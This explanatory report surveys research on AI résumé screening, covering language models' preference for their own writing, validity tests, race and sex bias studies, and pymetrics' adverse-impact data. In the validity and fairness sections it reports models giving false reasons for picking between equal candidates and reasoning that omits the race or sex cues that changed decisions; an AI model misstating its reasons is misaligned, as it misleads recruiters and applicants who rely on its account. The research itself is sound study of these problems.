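### Do language models favor applications written by language models?

Xu, Li and Jiang (2025), in *AI Self-preferencing in Algorithmic Hiring*, tested this with 2,245 résumés that people had written before AI writing tools became common. Language models wrote a new version of the summary at the top of each résumé, and each model then chose between its own summary and the human one.

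Most of the models strongly favored their own summaries over human-written ones. After controlling for measures of writing quality, the researchers estimated the bias at 67% to 82% for the larger models. These percentages are the difference between how often a model chose its own summary and how often it chose the human one. GPT-4o's bias of 82% means that it would choose its own summary about 91% of the time and the human one about 9%.

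Xu and colleagues also simulated shortlisting in 24 occupations. Each pool contained a human-written and a model-written version of five candidates' résumés, with four interview places available. The model-written versions were 23% to 60% more likely to make the shortlist.

It's less clear that models favor their own writing over other models' writing. GPT-4o, for example, tended to choose DeepSeek-V3's summaries over its own. *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (2026) reproduced four earlier papers on self-preference, none of them about hiring. It attributed an average of 89.6% of the measured effect to the models' uncertainty about which answer was better. Xu and colleagues' main comparison left out the job description and the rest of the résumé, which a real screening tool would normally use.

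That extra information seems to matter. Pagan and colleagues had 11 models write cover letters for the same candidates and nine models score them. When the nine saw only the letters, those by Gemini 3.5 Flash had the largest advantage, scoring 0.45 points above average. When they also saw the CVs, the largest advantage was only 0.12 points. All nine gave higher scores to letters that closely resembled the job advertisement, which could also explain why ChatGPT's CVs did well in Privacy International's trial.

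Small advantages can still change a shortlist. In the worst case Pagan and colleagues found, about two of the 25 better-matched candidates lost their places because a weaker candidate's letter came from a more favored model. About two also lost their places when every letter came from the same model, which the researchers attribute to scoring noise, though the letters may also have contained relevant information. Models wrote all the letters, so the study doesn't show how applicants who write their own would do.

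Employers may be able to reduce a model's bias toward its own writing. Xu and colleagues told the models to ignore whether a person or an AI had written the summary, which cut the bias from 79% to 30% for one model but only from 72% to 60% for another. Having each model vote alongside two much smaller ones reduced it to between 23% and 30%. The smaller models had little preference for their own writing, but they weren't necessarily good at choosing candidates.

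### Why a repeatable score can still be wrong

In Webster's study, the fast version of Grok gave nearly the same score each time it scored the same résumé, but it also gave very different candidates nearly the same score. For a job in human resources, it gave 92 to both an experienced HR manager and a call center manager with a degree in graphic design, and 89 to a finance manager. ChatGPT's fast version gave the same three people 83, 61 and 24.

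Repeating a test can make a wrong score look more trustworthy. In the essay-grading study, models were often consistently too harsh or too generous, so averaging more runs gave a more precise estimate of the wrong number. The same applies to deterministic tools. The parsing error that cut the analyst applicant's points from 80 to 50 would recur on every run, so a recruiter could find it by opening her résumé but not by running the tool again.

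## Do higher scores go to better candidates?

An employer needs independent evidence of who the better candidates are to check whether a tool favors them. In most tests, stronger candidates tend to get higher scores, and in a few studies software chose better candidates than recruiters did. But the link between scores and candidate quality is often weak, and few studies follow people after they are hired.

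### Four ways to judge a score

The easiest way to check a tool's scores is to compare them with recruiters' ratings, but recruiters don't agree with one another very closely. Campion (2025), in *Can Legal and Professional Personnel Selection Principles be Met With Machine Learning*, puts agreement between human raters at about 0.60, where 1 would be perfect. A tool could agree with recruiters as closely as they agree with each other and still share their mistakes.

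An employer can also use data it already has to check whether the tool would have picked its past hires, but this check is partly circular. If the employer never hired anyone with a career gap, a tool that rejects people with gaps will look accurate.

Researchers can also compare scores with qualifications on paper. They can build pairs of résumés that differ in one qualification, so they know in advance which should score higher. For example, the analyst applicant should score higher if she adds Tableau, which the employer wants, and changes nothing else. This test shows whether the software scores résumés sensibly, but not whether people who know Tableau do the job better.

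Later job performance is closest to what employers care about. They can measure it with supervisors' ratings, sales or how long people stay, but only for people they hired.

### Why performance is unknown for rejected applicants

*Hiring as Exploration* (Li, Raymond and Bergman, 2025) studied 88,666 applications to a large US company for jobs in consulting, financial analysis and data science. Recruiters rejected about 95% of applicants after reading their applications, and the company hired 0.6%, or roughly 530 people. The company can't know how the other 88,000 would have performed, including any good candidates its recruiters turned away. Researchers call this the selective labels problem.

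Studying only the people who got the job can give misleading results. *Decision Traces* (Shafiq, 2026) analyzed 10,765 insurance agents whom one company had hired. After a strict statistical correction, none of the 3,597 skills listed on their profiles predicted reaching a sales target. Agents with insurance experience reached the target less often than those without it (28.0% versus 33.7%).

This doesn't show that experience is useless. A manager who hires someone with no insurance experience has probably seen another strength, such as a convincing interview, so the inexperienced people who got hired may have been unusually good. Those who were turned down don't appear in the data. Shafiq also works for a company that supplied scoring software to this employer, and so has a commercial reason to argue that keywords don't work.

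### Can a language model pick the better of two résumés?

Castleman, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Validity in LLM-based Resume Screening*, worked around missing performance data by creating candidates whose correct ranking they knew. They collected 186 job advertisements from employers that use Greenhouse and had language models list each job's required and preferred qualifications. For each job, the models then wrote a résumé that met exactly the required qualifications.

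The researchers made weaker candidates by removing one, two or three required qualifications, and stronger ones by adding up to three preferred qualifications. The stronger candidate in each pair therefore had all of the weaker one's qualifications and at least one more. They also made pairs of equally qualified candidates by rewording a résumé and adding different signs of race and sex.

Nine general-purpose language models compared the pairs. A model could choose either candidate or decline to choose. The researchers calculated two measures:

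Criterion validity = pairs in which the model chose the better candidate / all pairs with a better candidate

Discriminant validity = pairs in which the model declined to choose / all pairs of equal candidates

For example, if a model compared 100 pairs of unequally qualified candidates and chose the better one in 80, the weaker one in 5 and neither in 15, its criterion validity would be 0.80. Choosing by coin flip would give 0.50. A perfect model would score 1 on both measures.

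Where the table gives two figures for criterion validity, the lower is for résumés written by Claude and the higher is for those written by Gemini. The last column covers only software engineering jobs.

| Model | Criterion validity, one qualification differs | Criterion validity, three differ | Discriminant validity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.87–0.93 | 0.99 | 0.95 |
| GPT-5 | 0.83–0.90 | 0.98–0.99 | 0.98 |
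| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.82–0.88 | 0.98 | 0.99 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 0.74–0.82 | 0.96–0.99 | 0.37 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 0.73–0.84 | 0.95–0.99 | 0.75 |
| DeepSeek 3.1 | 0.66–0.73 | 0.91–0.95 | 0.90 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.64–0.67 | 0.73–0.81 | 0.18 |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.50–0.59 | 0.86–0.97 | 0.72 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.44–0.50 | 0.76–0.88 | 0.96 |

Criterion validity ranged from 0.44 to 0.93 when only one qualification differed. Larger and newer models generally did better, and most models rarely made mistakes when three qualifications differed.

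### Most of the errors were refusals to choose

Llama 3.3 70B seldom preferred the weaker candidate, although its score of 0.44 looks worse than a coin flip. For software engineering jobs, averaged over all the differences, it chose the better candidate 72% of the time, declined to choose 26% of the time and chose the weaker one only about 2% of the time. For the typical model, 93% of errors were refusals. The exception was Llama 3.1 8B, which chose the weaker candidate in 65% of its errors.

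Refusals do little harm if a recruiter then reads both résumés. But many screening tools have to score or rank every applicant. A model that doesn't detect a difference between two candidates might give both a 7, and the software might then list them by application date. The better candidate could miss the shortlist even though the model didn't score her lower.

Some of the refusals also seem defensible. In one pair, the stronger candidate's résumé added only a claim of "technical curiosity and passion" for the field, which many recruiters would also ignore, and six of nine models declined to choose. In another pair, one candidate had a computer science degree and the other listed no education, and seven of eight models declined. The advertisement asked for a degree "or equivalent practical experience", so the models may have counted the second candidate's work history as equivalent.

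The reasons models gave for choosing between equal candidates are more worrying. Castleman and colleagues read some of them and found cases where a model described the candidates as equally qualified and then gave a false reason for its choice, such as "better formatting" when the formatting was similar. A recruiter who saw only the chosen candidate's résumé could not tell that the reason was false.

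### Real résumés and newer models

The researchers repeated the test with real résumés that people had posted on Reddit for feedback, again adding and removing qualifications. For software engineering jobs, criterion validity fell by 0.09 on average. Llama 3.3 70B's score fell from 0.72 to 0.43, which accounted for much of the decline, while Claude Sonnet 4's fell only from 0.97 to 0.92. Real applicants differ in many ways at once. One may have better skills while another has more experience, and the test leaves out such cases because they have no agreed right answer.

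When a person reworded the instructions, Gemma 3 12B's criterion validity fell from 0.96 to 0.69, although most models changed much less. Two vendors using the same model could get quite different results if they worded their instructions differently.

All nine models date from 2024 or 2025, and newer ones probably do better. But a more recent test, *Competence-Preserving Resume Perturbations Expose Presentation Sensitivity in LLM Screening*, used small models that were already old. It scored 102 fictitious candidates one at a time, as a screening tool would, and checked how often the stronger candidate in a pair got the higher score. With the better prompt format for each model, this happened in 55% to 78% of pairs, depending on the model. With two keyword-matching methods, it happened in just under 50%, about the same as guessing.

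Roy and colleagues' test, described earlier, used models from 2026 and had mixed results. No published study seems to have repeated Castleman and colleagues' test on the strongest models available in late 2026.

### Results by demographic group

Castleman and colleagues also checked which of two equal candidates the models chose. When only names suggested race and sex, models wrongly chose candidates from each group at similar rates, between 10% and 12%. When the résumés mentioned awards or organizations for a particular group, the rate was 14% for white men, 22% for white women, 24% for Black men and 25% for Black women.

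White men also had the lowest selection rates when models had to choose. The gap varied by model and job. GPT-5 showed almost no difference between groups, and the gaps were smaller or reversed for a sales job requiring German. The researchers suggest that developers may have overcorrected for earlier bias against women and Black applicants.

The paper reports that white software engineers did better than Black ones when models could decline to choose. This result is unreliable because the figures for race in those jobs are identical to the figures for sex, presumably because one set was copied by mistake.

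### Software compared with recruiters

Recruiters make mistakes too, so an employer can't decide whether to use a model just from knowing that it makes mistakes. Li, Raymond and Bergman cite a study in which recruiters for software engineering jobs spent a median of 31 seconds on each résumé.

Their own study compared the company's recruiters with two algorithms the researchers built. Both used past applications to predict whether the company would hire a candidate if it interviewed them. One chose the candidates with the highest predicted chances. The other also gave extra credit for uncertainty. If two applicants each had a predicted chance of 20%, it would choose the one whose true chance was harder to estimate, because the company would learn more from interviewing her.

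The company hired 10% of the people its recruiters chose to interview. The researchers estimated that it would have hired 32% of the first algorithm's choices and 27% of the second's. Many of the algorithms' choices never got an interview, so the researchers based their estimates on the results of similar applicants who did.

These estimates would be too high if recruiters had noticed weaknesses that the data didn't record. The researchers could check this because the company assigned applications to recruiters at random, and some recruiters were stricter than others. If recruiters were good at spotting hidden weaknesses, the candidates chosen by stricter recruiters should have done better in interviews, but they didn't.

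The two algorithms had opposite effects on diversity. Black and Hispanic applicants made up 9.4% of the people recruiters chose to interview. Their share would have fallen to 4.2% with the first algorithm and risen to 24.3% with the second. To the researchers' knowledge, most commercial hiring algorithms work like the first. An employer using one of these could therefore improve its hiring rate while interviewing a less diverse group of candidates.

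### An experiment with real interviews

*Bias and Productivity in Humans and Algorithms* (Cowgill, 2020) tested a hiring algorithm in practice. A large company trained the algorithm on four years of applications to predict which candidates would get an offer. The algorithm then scored about 40,000 applicants for a software engineering job and flagged about 800 with at least a 10% predicted chance of an offer.

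The company guaranteed interviews to a random half of the flagged group and sent the rest through its usual screening by recruiters. The interviewers didn't know about the experiment. Cowgill compared the two halves to estimate how well candidates did if the algorithm rated them highly but recruiters would have rejected them.

These candidates passed their interviews 37% of the time. They were 14% more likely to pass than candidates whom both the algorithm and the recruiters chose, and 18% more likely to accept an offer. Once hired, they were 0.2 to 0.4 standard deviations more productive.

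The gains came mainly from people with less conventional backgrounds, such as those without a referral, previous experience or a degree from an elite college. Cowgill attributes this to recruiters' inconsistency. They rejected most such candidates but interviewed a few, and the algorithm could learn from how those few did. If recruiters had rejected them all, the algorithm would have had no data on how such candidates perform.

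The productivity result is the least certain. Cowgill measured productivity by the lines of code that people added and deleted, and a good programmer may need fewer lines. The paper's figures also imply that only about 40 people in the guaranteed group were hired because of the algorithm. The 2020 draft still has placeholders for some of the comparisons.

The experiment also used scores only to give candidates interviews, never to take interviews away. The results therefore support using software to find good candidates whom recruiters have missed, but they provide much less evidence about automatically rejecting everyone below a cut-off.

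### Commercial tools and later careers

Companies or researchers built those algorithms for a single employer. *A Brave New World of Hiring* (Avery, Ip and colleagues, 2026) tested two commercial products. The researchers advertised three kinds of tech job in the US in 2024 and received 3,296 applications. A widely used résumé screener scored about 3,000 of the applicants from 0 to 100. About 1,000 also recorded answers to interview questions, and an AI tool and professional recruiters both scored those answers.

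The researchers didn't use the scores to reject anyone, so they could follow people with low scores as well as high ones. They looked up applicants on LinkedIn a year later and found about 80% of them. Around 44% had a new job or role.

Candidates whose interview scores from the AI tool were one standard deviation higher were 7.2 percentage points more likely to find a new job. The difference was 3.9 points for recruiters' interview scores and 4.3 points for the résumé screener's scores. All three scores predicted individual outcomes poorly. The AI tool's interview scores explained 2% of the variation in who found a new job, and each of the others explained less than 1%.

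Avery and colleagues conclude that the AI tool predicted success "substantially better" than recruiters. The evidence is clearest for whether people held a senior job, an outcome the researchers hadn't planned to study when they registered the experiment. The résumé screener's scores had no relationship with seniority. For new jobs, the difference between the AI tool and the recruiters could be due to chance.

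Getting a job also doesn't show that someone does it well. Over 60% of the Fortune 100 used the interview platform, so some applicants may have found jobs partly because another employer scored them with the same software. If so, the software helped cause the outcome it was supposed to predict.

Many applicants also dropped out before recording an interview, which makes a more accurate score less useful. Only 40% of applicants invited to record one did so, while 85% of those who didn't need an interview confirmed that they were still interested. Among applicants with the top 10% of résumé scores, the figures were 44% and 92%.

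Software can also give recruiters new information instead of replacing their judgment. *Quantifying the Benefits of AI-Assisted Recruitment* (Aka, Palikot and colleagues, 2025) reports two field experiments in which recruiters shortlisted some candidates using AI interview results and others from résumés alone. The candidates shortlisted using AI interviews had a higher pass rate in a final human interview, by 17.5 percentage points in one experiment and 20 in the other. The final interviewers didn't know how each candidate had been shortlisted. Both estimates are imprecise. The first estimate is consistent with a gain of about 1 to 34 points, and the second with anything from a small loss to a gain of 43.

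### Do scores predict job performance?

The strongest case that higher scores can go to better candidates is Campion's review of nearly 20 studies published since 2016. It concludes that machine learning predicts job performance at least as well as existing hiring methods. In one study, a model used schoolteachers' applications to predict their performance and whether they would leave. In others, models predicted supervisors' ratings from written assessments or video interviews.

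The correlation with performance was typically about 0.20, or 0.40 after statistical corrections. These corrections are meant to account for errors in performance ratings and for employers being able to rate only the people they hired. The corrected figure is therefore an estimate, and Shafiq notes that later research has lowered many such estimates.

One way to interpret a correlation is to imagine picking two applicants at random and asking how often the one with the higher score would do the job better. If scores and performance both follow bell curves and have a correlation of r, the probability is:

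0.5 + arcsin(r) / π

If a screening score has a correlation of 0.20 with job performance, the higher-scoring of two candidates will be the better performer 56% of the time. With a correlation of 0.40, this rises to 63%. Language models in Castleman and colleagues' test did much better than this at picking the more qualified candidate, but their task was easier than predicting job performance, because résumés leave out much of what determines how well people will work.

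Campion's conclusion may not apply to a particular product. Many of the studies used models built and tested for specific jobs with good data, which Campion says such customized methods need. The review's claim that machine learning is "incapable of subjectivity and bias" is also too strong, because a model that learns from biased ratings can reproduce the bias consistently.

There is even less evidence about job performance for tools that score candidates by prompting a language model. *From Matching Models to Recruiting Agents* (2026) describes Jabarian and Henkel's randomized trial of AI voice interviews, which tracked job offers, retention and productivity. However, human recruiters still evaluated the candidates in that trial. The review also cites a study of 15 service-sector firms in which managers who more often overruled a job test tended to make worse hires. According to the review,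 neither result shows that a language model's scores are valid.

### How many qualified people do these tools reject?

*Hidden Workers* drew attention to this problem in 2021, reporting that 88% of employers believed they were screening out qualified high-skills candidates. That figure doesn't show how many qualified candidates employers rejected, or whether recruiters reading the same applications would have rejected fewer.

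Cowgill's experiment suggests that recruiters reject many qualified people too, since more than a third of the candidates whom only the algorithm picked went on to pass their interviews. Some of these rejections are unavoidable. If 50 qualified people apply and the employer can interview only ten, it will reject at least 40 of them, however good its software is.

The best evidence about people with low scores comes from Avery and colleagues, because they followed everyone they could find. An applicant with an average score from the commercial résumé screener had about a 43% chance of having a new job or role a year later. An applicant one standard deviation below average, who would have ranked behind roughly five out of six applicants, still had about a 39% chance.

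## Do language models treat equal résumés differently by race, sex, age or disability?

Language models sometimes treat equal résumés differently because of the applicant's name. In tests of chat models, the average gap is usually a few percentage points or less. One model from 2023 favored white and male names, while later ones mostly favor Black and female names slightly or show no clear gap. The main tests covered only race and sex.

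### How a paired-résumé test works

Researchers could test whether a name affects the analyst applicant's chances by sending out her résumé under two names, such as Emily and Lakisha, and changing nothing else. If the résumés with the name Emily get more replies over thousands of such pairs, the name must be the reason.

Economists developed this test to study human employers. In the best-known early example, Bertrand and Mullainathan answered newspaper job ads in Boston and Chicago with fictitious résumés. Résumés with distinctively white names received 50% more callbacks than those with distinctively Black names, according to the Becker Friedman Institute's *A Discrimination Report Card* (2024).

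In *Systemic Discrimination Among Large U.S. Employers*, Kline, Rose and Walters repeated the test on a much larger scale, sending about 84,000 applications for entry-level jobs at 108 large companies, usually four pairs per job. Within 30 days, employers contacted 25.1% of the applicants with white names and 23.0% of those with Black names, a gap of about 2.1 percentage points.

Companies varied widely around the average. The most discriminatory fifth of companies accounted for nearly half of the contacts that Black applicants lost. Men and women did equally well overall, but some companies favored men and others favored women. Applicants over 40 were 0.6 percentage points less likely to hear back.

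Some of these employers may have used screening software, but Kline and colleagues think screening algorithms are unlikely to explain the differences between employers, because the gaps were similar whichever outside company ran the employer's hiring website.

### What Amazon's tool learned

A model can learn proxies for sex from past hiring. If an employer has mostly hired men, the word "women's" will rarely appear on successful résumés, and a model trained on them may learn to penalize it. According to Yashwant and colleagues, Amazon's recruiting tool did penalize the word. Reuters reported on the tool, which Amazon abandoned, in 2018.

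Deleting that word would leave subtler clues. *Gender, Race, and Intersectional Bias in Resume Screening via Language Model Retrieval* (Wilson and Caliskan, 2024) cites research in which women more often used words like "cared" and "volunteered", while men more often used words like "repaired" and "competed". These differences correlated with who got hired.

General-purpose language models learn associations between names and other words from huge amounts of text, rather than from one employer's decisions. Developers then train chat models further to give acceptable answers. This makes it hard to predict, without testing, which groups a model will favor.

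### Fourteen models and 24,024 pairs of candidates

*Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (Gao, Jiang and Yan, 2026) reports the largest of these tests, which covered 14 models released between May 2023 and April 2026. The researchers created four pairs of fictitious candidates for each of about 6,000 real advertisements for entry-level US jobs. The candidates in a pair had the same education, work history, age and sex. Only their names differed, with one distinctively Black and the other distinctively white.

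Each model judged all 24,024 pairs, seeing one candidate at a time. The instructions told it to act as an HR hiring manager and answer "yes" or "no" to a phone screen, without giving a reason. The researchers then calculated the callback gap:

gap = (% of white-named candidates who got a "yes") − (% of Black-named candidates who got a "yes")

The gap is positive when white-named candidates get more yes answers than Black-named ones. Only pairs in which the two candidates get different answers contribute to it. GPT-3.5-turbo output "yes" for only the white-named candidate in 953 pairs and for only the Black-named candidate in 443, so the gap was (953 − 443) / 24,024, or 2.12 percentage points.

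The researchers tested for sex gaps in the same way, with 48,048 pairs for each of 13 models. In the table, a positive gap favors men, and "n.s." means the gap could easily be due to chance. The models are listed roughly from oldest to newest.

| Model | "Yes" answers in the race test | Race gap (points) | Sex gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 91% | +2.12 | +1.92 |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 25% | −0.35 (n.s.) | −5.80 |
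| GPT-4o-mini | 48% | −0.61 | −1.85 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 42% | −3.01 | −0.84 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 46% | −0.70 | −0.41 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 52% | −0.16 (n.s.) | −0.53 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 40% | −0.37 | −0.03 (n.s.) |
| GPT-oss-120b | 13% | −0.16 (n.s.) | −0.68 |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 44% | −1.04 | −2.12 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 58% | −0.40 | Not tested |
| Qwen3.5 397B | 49% | −1.04 | −0.63 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 78% | −0.14 (n.s.) | +0.11 (n.s.) |
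| Gemma 4 31B | 53% | −0.67 | −0.18 |
| GLM-5.1 | 65% | −1.60 | −0.67 |

GPT-3.5-turbo was the only model that favored white names and the only one that clearly favored men. Nine of the 13 later models favored Black names, or seven after a strict correction for testing many models. Ten of the 12 later models in the sex test favored women, or nine after the same correction.

Gao and colleagues describe GPT-3.5-turbo's race gap as larger than the gap among human employers, which they put at 1.6 points after adjusting for employer and occupation. However, the model's gap is about the same size as the main estimate for human employers, which is 2.1 points.

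### How much these gaps matter

Only Claude 3 Haiku's gap in favor of women is large enough to fail the 80% rule. The published figures imply that it answered yes for about 22% of men and 28% of women, an impact ratio of 0.79. All the other ratios are above 0.9.

When a model accepts almost everyone, its impact ratio can be close to 1 even if it rejects one group noticeably more often than another. GPT-3.5-turbo had an impact ratio of 0.98 for race, but it rejected about 10% of Black-named candidates and 8% of white-named ones. Black-named candidates were about a quarter more likely to be rejected.

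A model with no average gap between groups can still give two equal candidates different answers. GPT-5.4-mini did so in 1,775 pairs (7.4%), but the white-named and Black-named candidates each won about half of them. The model may have reacted to particular names, or its answers may have varied by chance, which can happen even at a temperature of zero.

The change in direction since 2023 is less certain than the individual gaps. GPT-3.5-turbo was the only model tested from that year, and others of its generation might have behaved differently. Gao and colleagues suggest that developers' later training changed the models' preferences, but they didn't test this. Release date alone can't explain the differences between models, because two Llama models released four months apart had gaps of 3.01 and 0.16 points.

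The task was also simpler than real screening. The models received the company, job title, location and posting date, but not a full job description, so they had few requirements to compare candidates with. GPT-oss-120b's results call for extra caution because its yes rate was 13% in the race test and 45% in the sex test. The instructions were the same in both, and the difference is unexplained.

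### An earlier study that found the opposite

Wilson and Caliskan used three embedding models to rank 554 real résumés by their cosine similarity to 571 job descriptions from nine occupations.

The researchers gave the résumés names associated with Black men, Black women, white men or white women, then selected the 10% most similar to each job description. Without bias, each group should have made up an equal share of those selected. Testing three models on nine occupations gave 27 tests for race and 27 for sex.

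White names had a significant advantage in 85% of the race tests and Black names in 9%. Male names had a significant advantage in 52% of the sex tests and female names in 11%. Black men did worst, losing to white men in all 27 direct comparisons. These percentages measure how often a preference was significant, not its size, so they can't be compared with a callback gap of two or three percentage points.

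The result for race also depended on which names Wilson and Caliskan chose. In the main test, they used white names that were about 5.5 times as common in a large collection of text as the Black names, to reflect the two groups' shares of the US population. When they used equally common names instead, Black names had the advantage in 52% of tests and white names in 22%.

The models may therefore have responded partly to how familiar a name was. That could still disadvantage Black applicants, because distinctively Black names are often rarer. But a vendor could make the same model look biased in either direction by choosing which names to test.

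When résumés contained only a name and job title, significant sex differences appeared in 85% of tests, up from 63% with full résumés. All of the increase came from tests that favored women.

### What happens with more realistic instructions

A company might try to prevent bias by telling the model not to discriminate. *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability* (Karvonen and Marks, 2025) tested four such instructions on commercial and open models, using real IT résumés with different names. With simple prompts, the instructions kept gaps in interview rates close to zero.

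The gaps came back when the researchers added details an employer might include. They gave the models Meta's name, a job location and a description of the company's culture from its careers page. GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash then favored Black candidates by 6 to 9 percentage points. The gap for a smaller model from Mistral rose from 2 points to 11.

Asking the three commercial models to reason before answering removed the gap, but telling them to accept only the top 10% of candidates brought it back. Every gap favored Black over white candidates and women over men. The researchers suspected that the diversity language in Meta's description caused the gap, but removing it made little difference.

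The models' written reasons didn't reveal the unequal treatment. Claude Sonnet 4 reversed its decision on 63 résumés when the researchers changed the candidate's apparent race or sex, but its reasoning mentioned neither.

Removing names might not have been enough either. Karvonen and Marks added membership in a college's alumni network to anonymous résumés. Several models favored candidates linked to Howard or Morehouse, which are historically Black institutions, over those linked to Georgetown or Emory. College names also signal other things, such as prestige, so race may not explain the whole difference.

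The researchers then tried changing the models themselves. A language model represents text internally as long lists of numbers. They compared its average numbers for texts signaling different races or sexes, and treated the difference as a direction. During screening, they moved each candidate to the midpoint along that direction:

adjusted numbers = original numbers − (position along the direction − midpoint) × direction

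This reduced the gaps to less than 2.5 points in every case and usually to less than 1. The models' scores on a general knowledge test fell by 0.1 to 3.7 points. The method requires access to a model's internal numbers, so vendors could use it with an open model but not with one they access only through another company's service.

### Why the results disagree

Differences between older and newer models explain part of the disagreement. The chat models from 2024 onward that Gao and colleagues tested leaned in the same direction as those Karvonen and Marks tested. Castleman and colleagues also found that white men were at a disadvantage when models had to choose between equal candidates. Wilson and Caliskan tested embedding models built on an older language model.

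Developers train embedding models like those mainly to give related texts similar vectors, while they train chat models to answer questions acceptably, which may include avoiding discrimination against women and minorities. An employer whose tool uses embeddings therefore can't assume that a recent chat model's good results apply to that tool.

Forcing a tool to choose between two equal résumés can magnify a tiny difference in their scores. If it consistently gives one a similarity score of 0.701 and the other 0.700, it will pick the first every time unless it can decline to choose or rounds both scores to 70%.

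Studies also differ in what they compare. Webster compared résumés with names to the same résumés without them. The fast version of Gemini gave an underqualified candidate lower scores with a Black, Hispanic or white name than with no name. The fast version of Claude gave a well-qualified candidate higher scores with either a male or a female name. These results show that adding a name can change a score, but not that the model scores one group higher than another.

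### Age, disability and caste

None of these language-model tests isolates the effect of age. Gao and colleagues gave both candidates in each pair the same age. Wilson and Caliskan varied only race and sex, as did Karvonen and Marks.

Age is also harder to change without affecting qualifications. To make the analyst applicant 20 years older, researchers would have to add 20 years of experience or leave a long gap. Kline and colleagues avoided this by changing the year of high school graduation while giving applicants of every age two or three previous jobs. A similar design would work for software, although a tool might treat the missing years as a career gap.

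Wilson and Caliskan cite a 2024 study by Glazko and colleagues in which ChatGPT put résumés that mentioned a disability-related award in first place only 25% of the time, although an extra award should normally help a candidate. Karvonen and Marks cite a 2025 study by Kamruzzaman and Kim that documented bias against candidates with disabilities. Disabilities differ from one another much more than two names do, so a result for one condition or one way of disclosing it may not apply to others.

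The evidence on caste is mixed. Roy and colleagues gave some résumés surnames associated with India's Scheduled Castes and Scheduled Tribes, which have constitutional protection, and gave the rest other Indian surnames. They found no significant overall difference in scores or shortlisting. One earlier study they summarize found that models shortlisted candidates with dominant-caste names more often. Another detected no significant effect when researchers changed the names in interview transcripts.

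Some individual scores differed sharply. DeepSeek gave the same weakened résumé for a surgeon 30 points under the name Rahul Damor and 70 under Rahul Tiwari. Of the two surnames, only Damor belongs to a protected group. In another case, the protected-group name scored higher. The researchers picked these examples after seeing the results, so the differences may reflect chance rather than caste.

The same researchers tested names associated with five racial and ethnic groups in the US. Of the four models, only Nemotron gave significantly different scores, in 29 comparisons. For one surgeon's résumé, its median score was 78 with Hispanic male names and 85 with South Asian female names.

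### A test for tracking systems

In August 2026, Yashwant and colleagues published a method for testing the matching software in applicant tracking systems. A language model writes some résumés that match the job and some that don't, all without personal details. It then adds signs of sex, ethnic origin, age, disability, language or distance from the workplace. Including unqualified candidates helps show whether a tool unfairly promotes some people, as well as whether it unfairly rejects others.

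The matching software ranks the résumés, and nine measures compare the results with those for the original versions. In an example with five jobs and 100 fictitious candidates per job, 86 of 90 checks passed, four needed investigation and none failed. Three of those four concerned the general quality of the ranking, including one for the résumés with no added details.

The example can't show the effect of age or disability alone because the details were added in groups. The version whose score changed most described an older woman with a disability instead of a young man without one. The same method could test each characteristic separately, but it would need more versions.

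A more serious weakness is that the software ranked each version only against candidates with the same added details. If it deducted the same number of points from every older woman with a disability, their order wouldn't change, and the software would still pass the measures based on rank, including the impact ratio. In a real applicant pool, these women would compete with everyone else and rank lower. Only the direct comparison of scores would reveal the penalty. In the actual test, the average score changes were small and slightly positive.

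### Why a model's results don't settle the question for a product

These studies tested models or research systems, not products that employers buy. A product may remove names, summarize the résumé, use a model trained on hiring data, apply knockout rules and set a cut-off. Any of these steps could reduce a gap or create a new one. For example, Wilson and Caliskan didn't train their models further on hiring data, according to a quotation in the Tech Policy Lab's *TPL research on AI hiring bias sparks critical conversation* (2025), but a vendor might.

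Test results for the underlying model therefore can't prove that a vendor's product is fair or that it discriminates. Two customers of the same vendor could also get different results. In Karvonen and Marks's tests, adding a company description or a top-10% rule was enough to create a gap, and an employer might enter these details itself.

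## What did one deployed tool do across four million applications?

In the vendor pymetrics' records of real applicants, its models recommended Black applicants about 90% as often as white ones across all jobs, which meets the 80% rule. But when Bommasani and colleagues looked at each job separately, they found adverse impact against Black applicants in about one in ten of the positions they could check. The models also rejected some people for every job they applied to, more often than chance would predict.

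### How pymetrics scored applicants

Suppose the analyst applicant applies to a bank that uses pymetrics. She would play 12 or 16 online games, and a model built for this job would recommend her if she scored above 0.5. One game measures players' tolerance for risk from their behavior as they pop balloons.

Pymetrics trained the model using at least 50 of the bank's analysts as examples of people to recommend and random profiles from its own database as examples of people not to recommend. A high score therefore means that the applicant plays the games more like the bank's analysts than like pymetrics players in general. Even if the bank chose only its best analysts, pymetrics did not train the model to distinguish them from weaker ones at the bank.

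Pymetrics stored the applicant's results and let people play its games only once every 330 days. If she applied two months later to an insurer that also used pymetrics, the insurer's model would score the same results. Twelve of the games were the same for every job.

### What the researchers had

The data contain 4,197,168 applications from 3,372,132 people for 1,746 positions at 156 employers. They cover December 2018 to December 2022. About half of the employers had annual revenue of at least $5 billion. The jobs ranged from moving materials by hand, which attracted about 13% of applications, to financial analysis and software development. The data include 555 different models, although the trade site HR Dive reports that the researchers used one algorithm for all positions.

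Pymetrics supplied the data voluntarily. Under the agreement, it could review the paper for 30 days and remove confidential information, but it couldn't veto the findings. Harver, another hiring software company, bought pymetrics in August 2022.

### How an average can hide adverse impact

The researchers used two tests for each position. The first was the impact ratio, which compares a group's selection rate with that of the group selected most often. The second checked whether the difference could easily be due to chance:

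z = (highest rate − group's rate) / √(p × (1 − p) × (1/n₁ + 1/n₂))

Here p is the selection rate for the two groups combined, and n₁ and n₂ are the numbers of applicants in each group. The researchers counted a position as having adverse impact if the ratio was below 0.8 and z was at least 1.96, the usual threshold for statistical significance.

Suppose 100 people from each of two groups apply for a job, and the model recommends 40 from group A and 60 from group B. The impact ratio is 0.67 and z is 2.83, so the job meets both conditions. With only 30 applicants from each group and the same selection rates, the ratio would still be 0.67, but z would fall to 1.55 and the test would no longer detect adverse impact.

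Now suppose the same vendor screens applicants for a second job, where the rates are reversed:

| Job | Group A recommended | Group B recommended | Impact ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finance | 40 of 100 | 60 of 100 | 0.67 for group A |
| Warehouse | 60 of 100 | 40 of 100 | 0.67 for group B |
| Both together | 100 of 200 | 100 of 200 | 1.00 |

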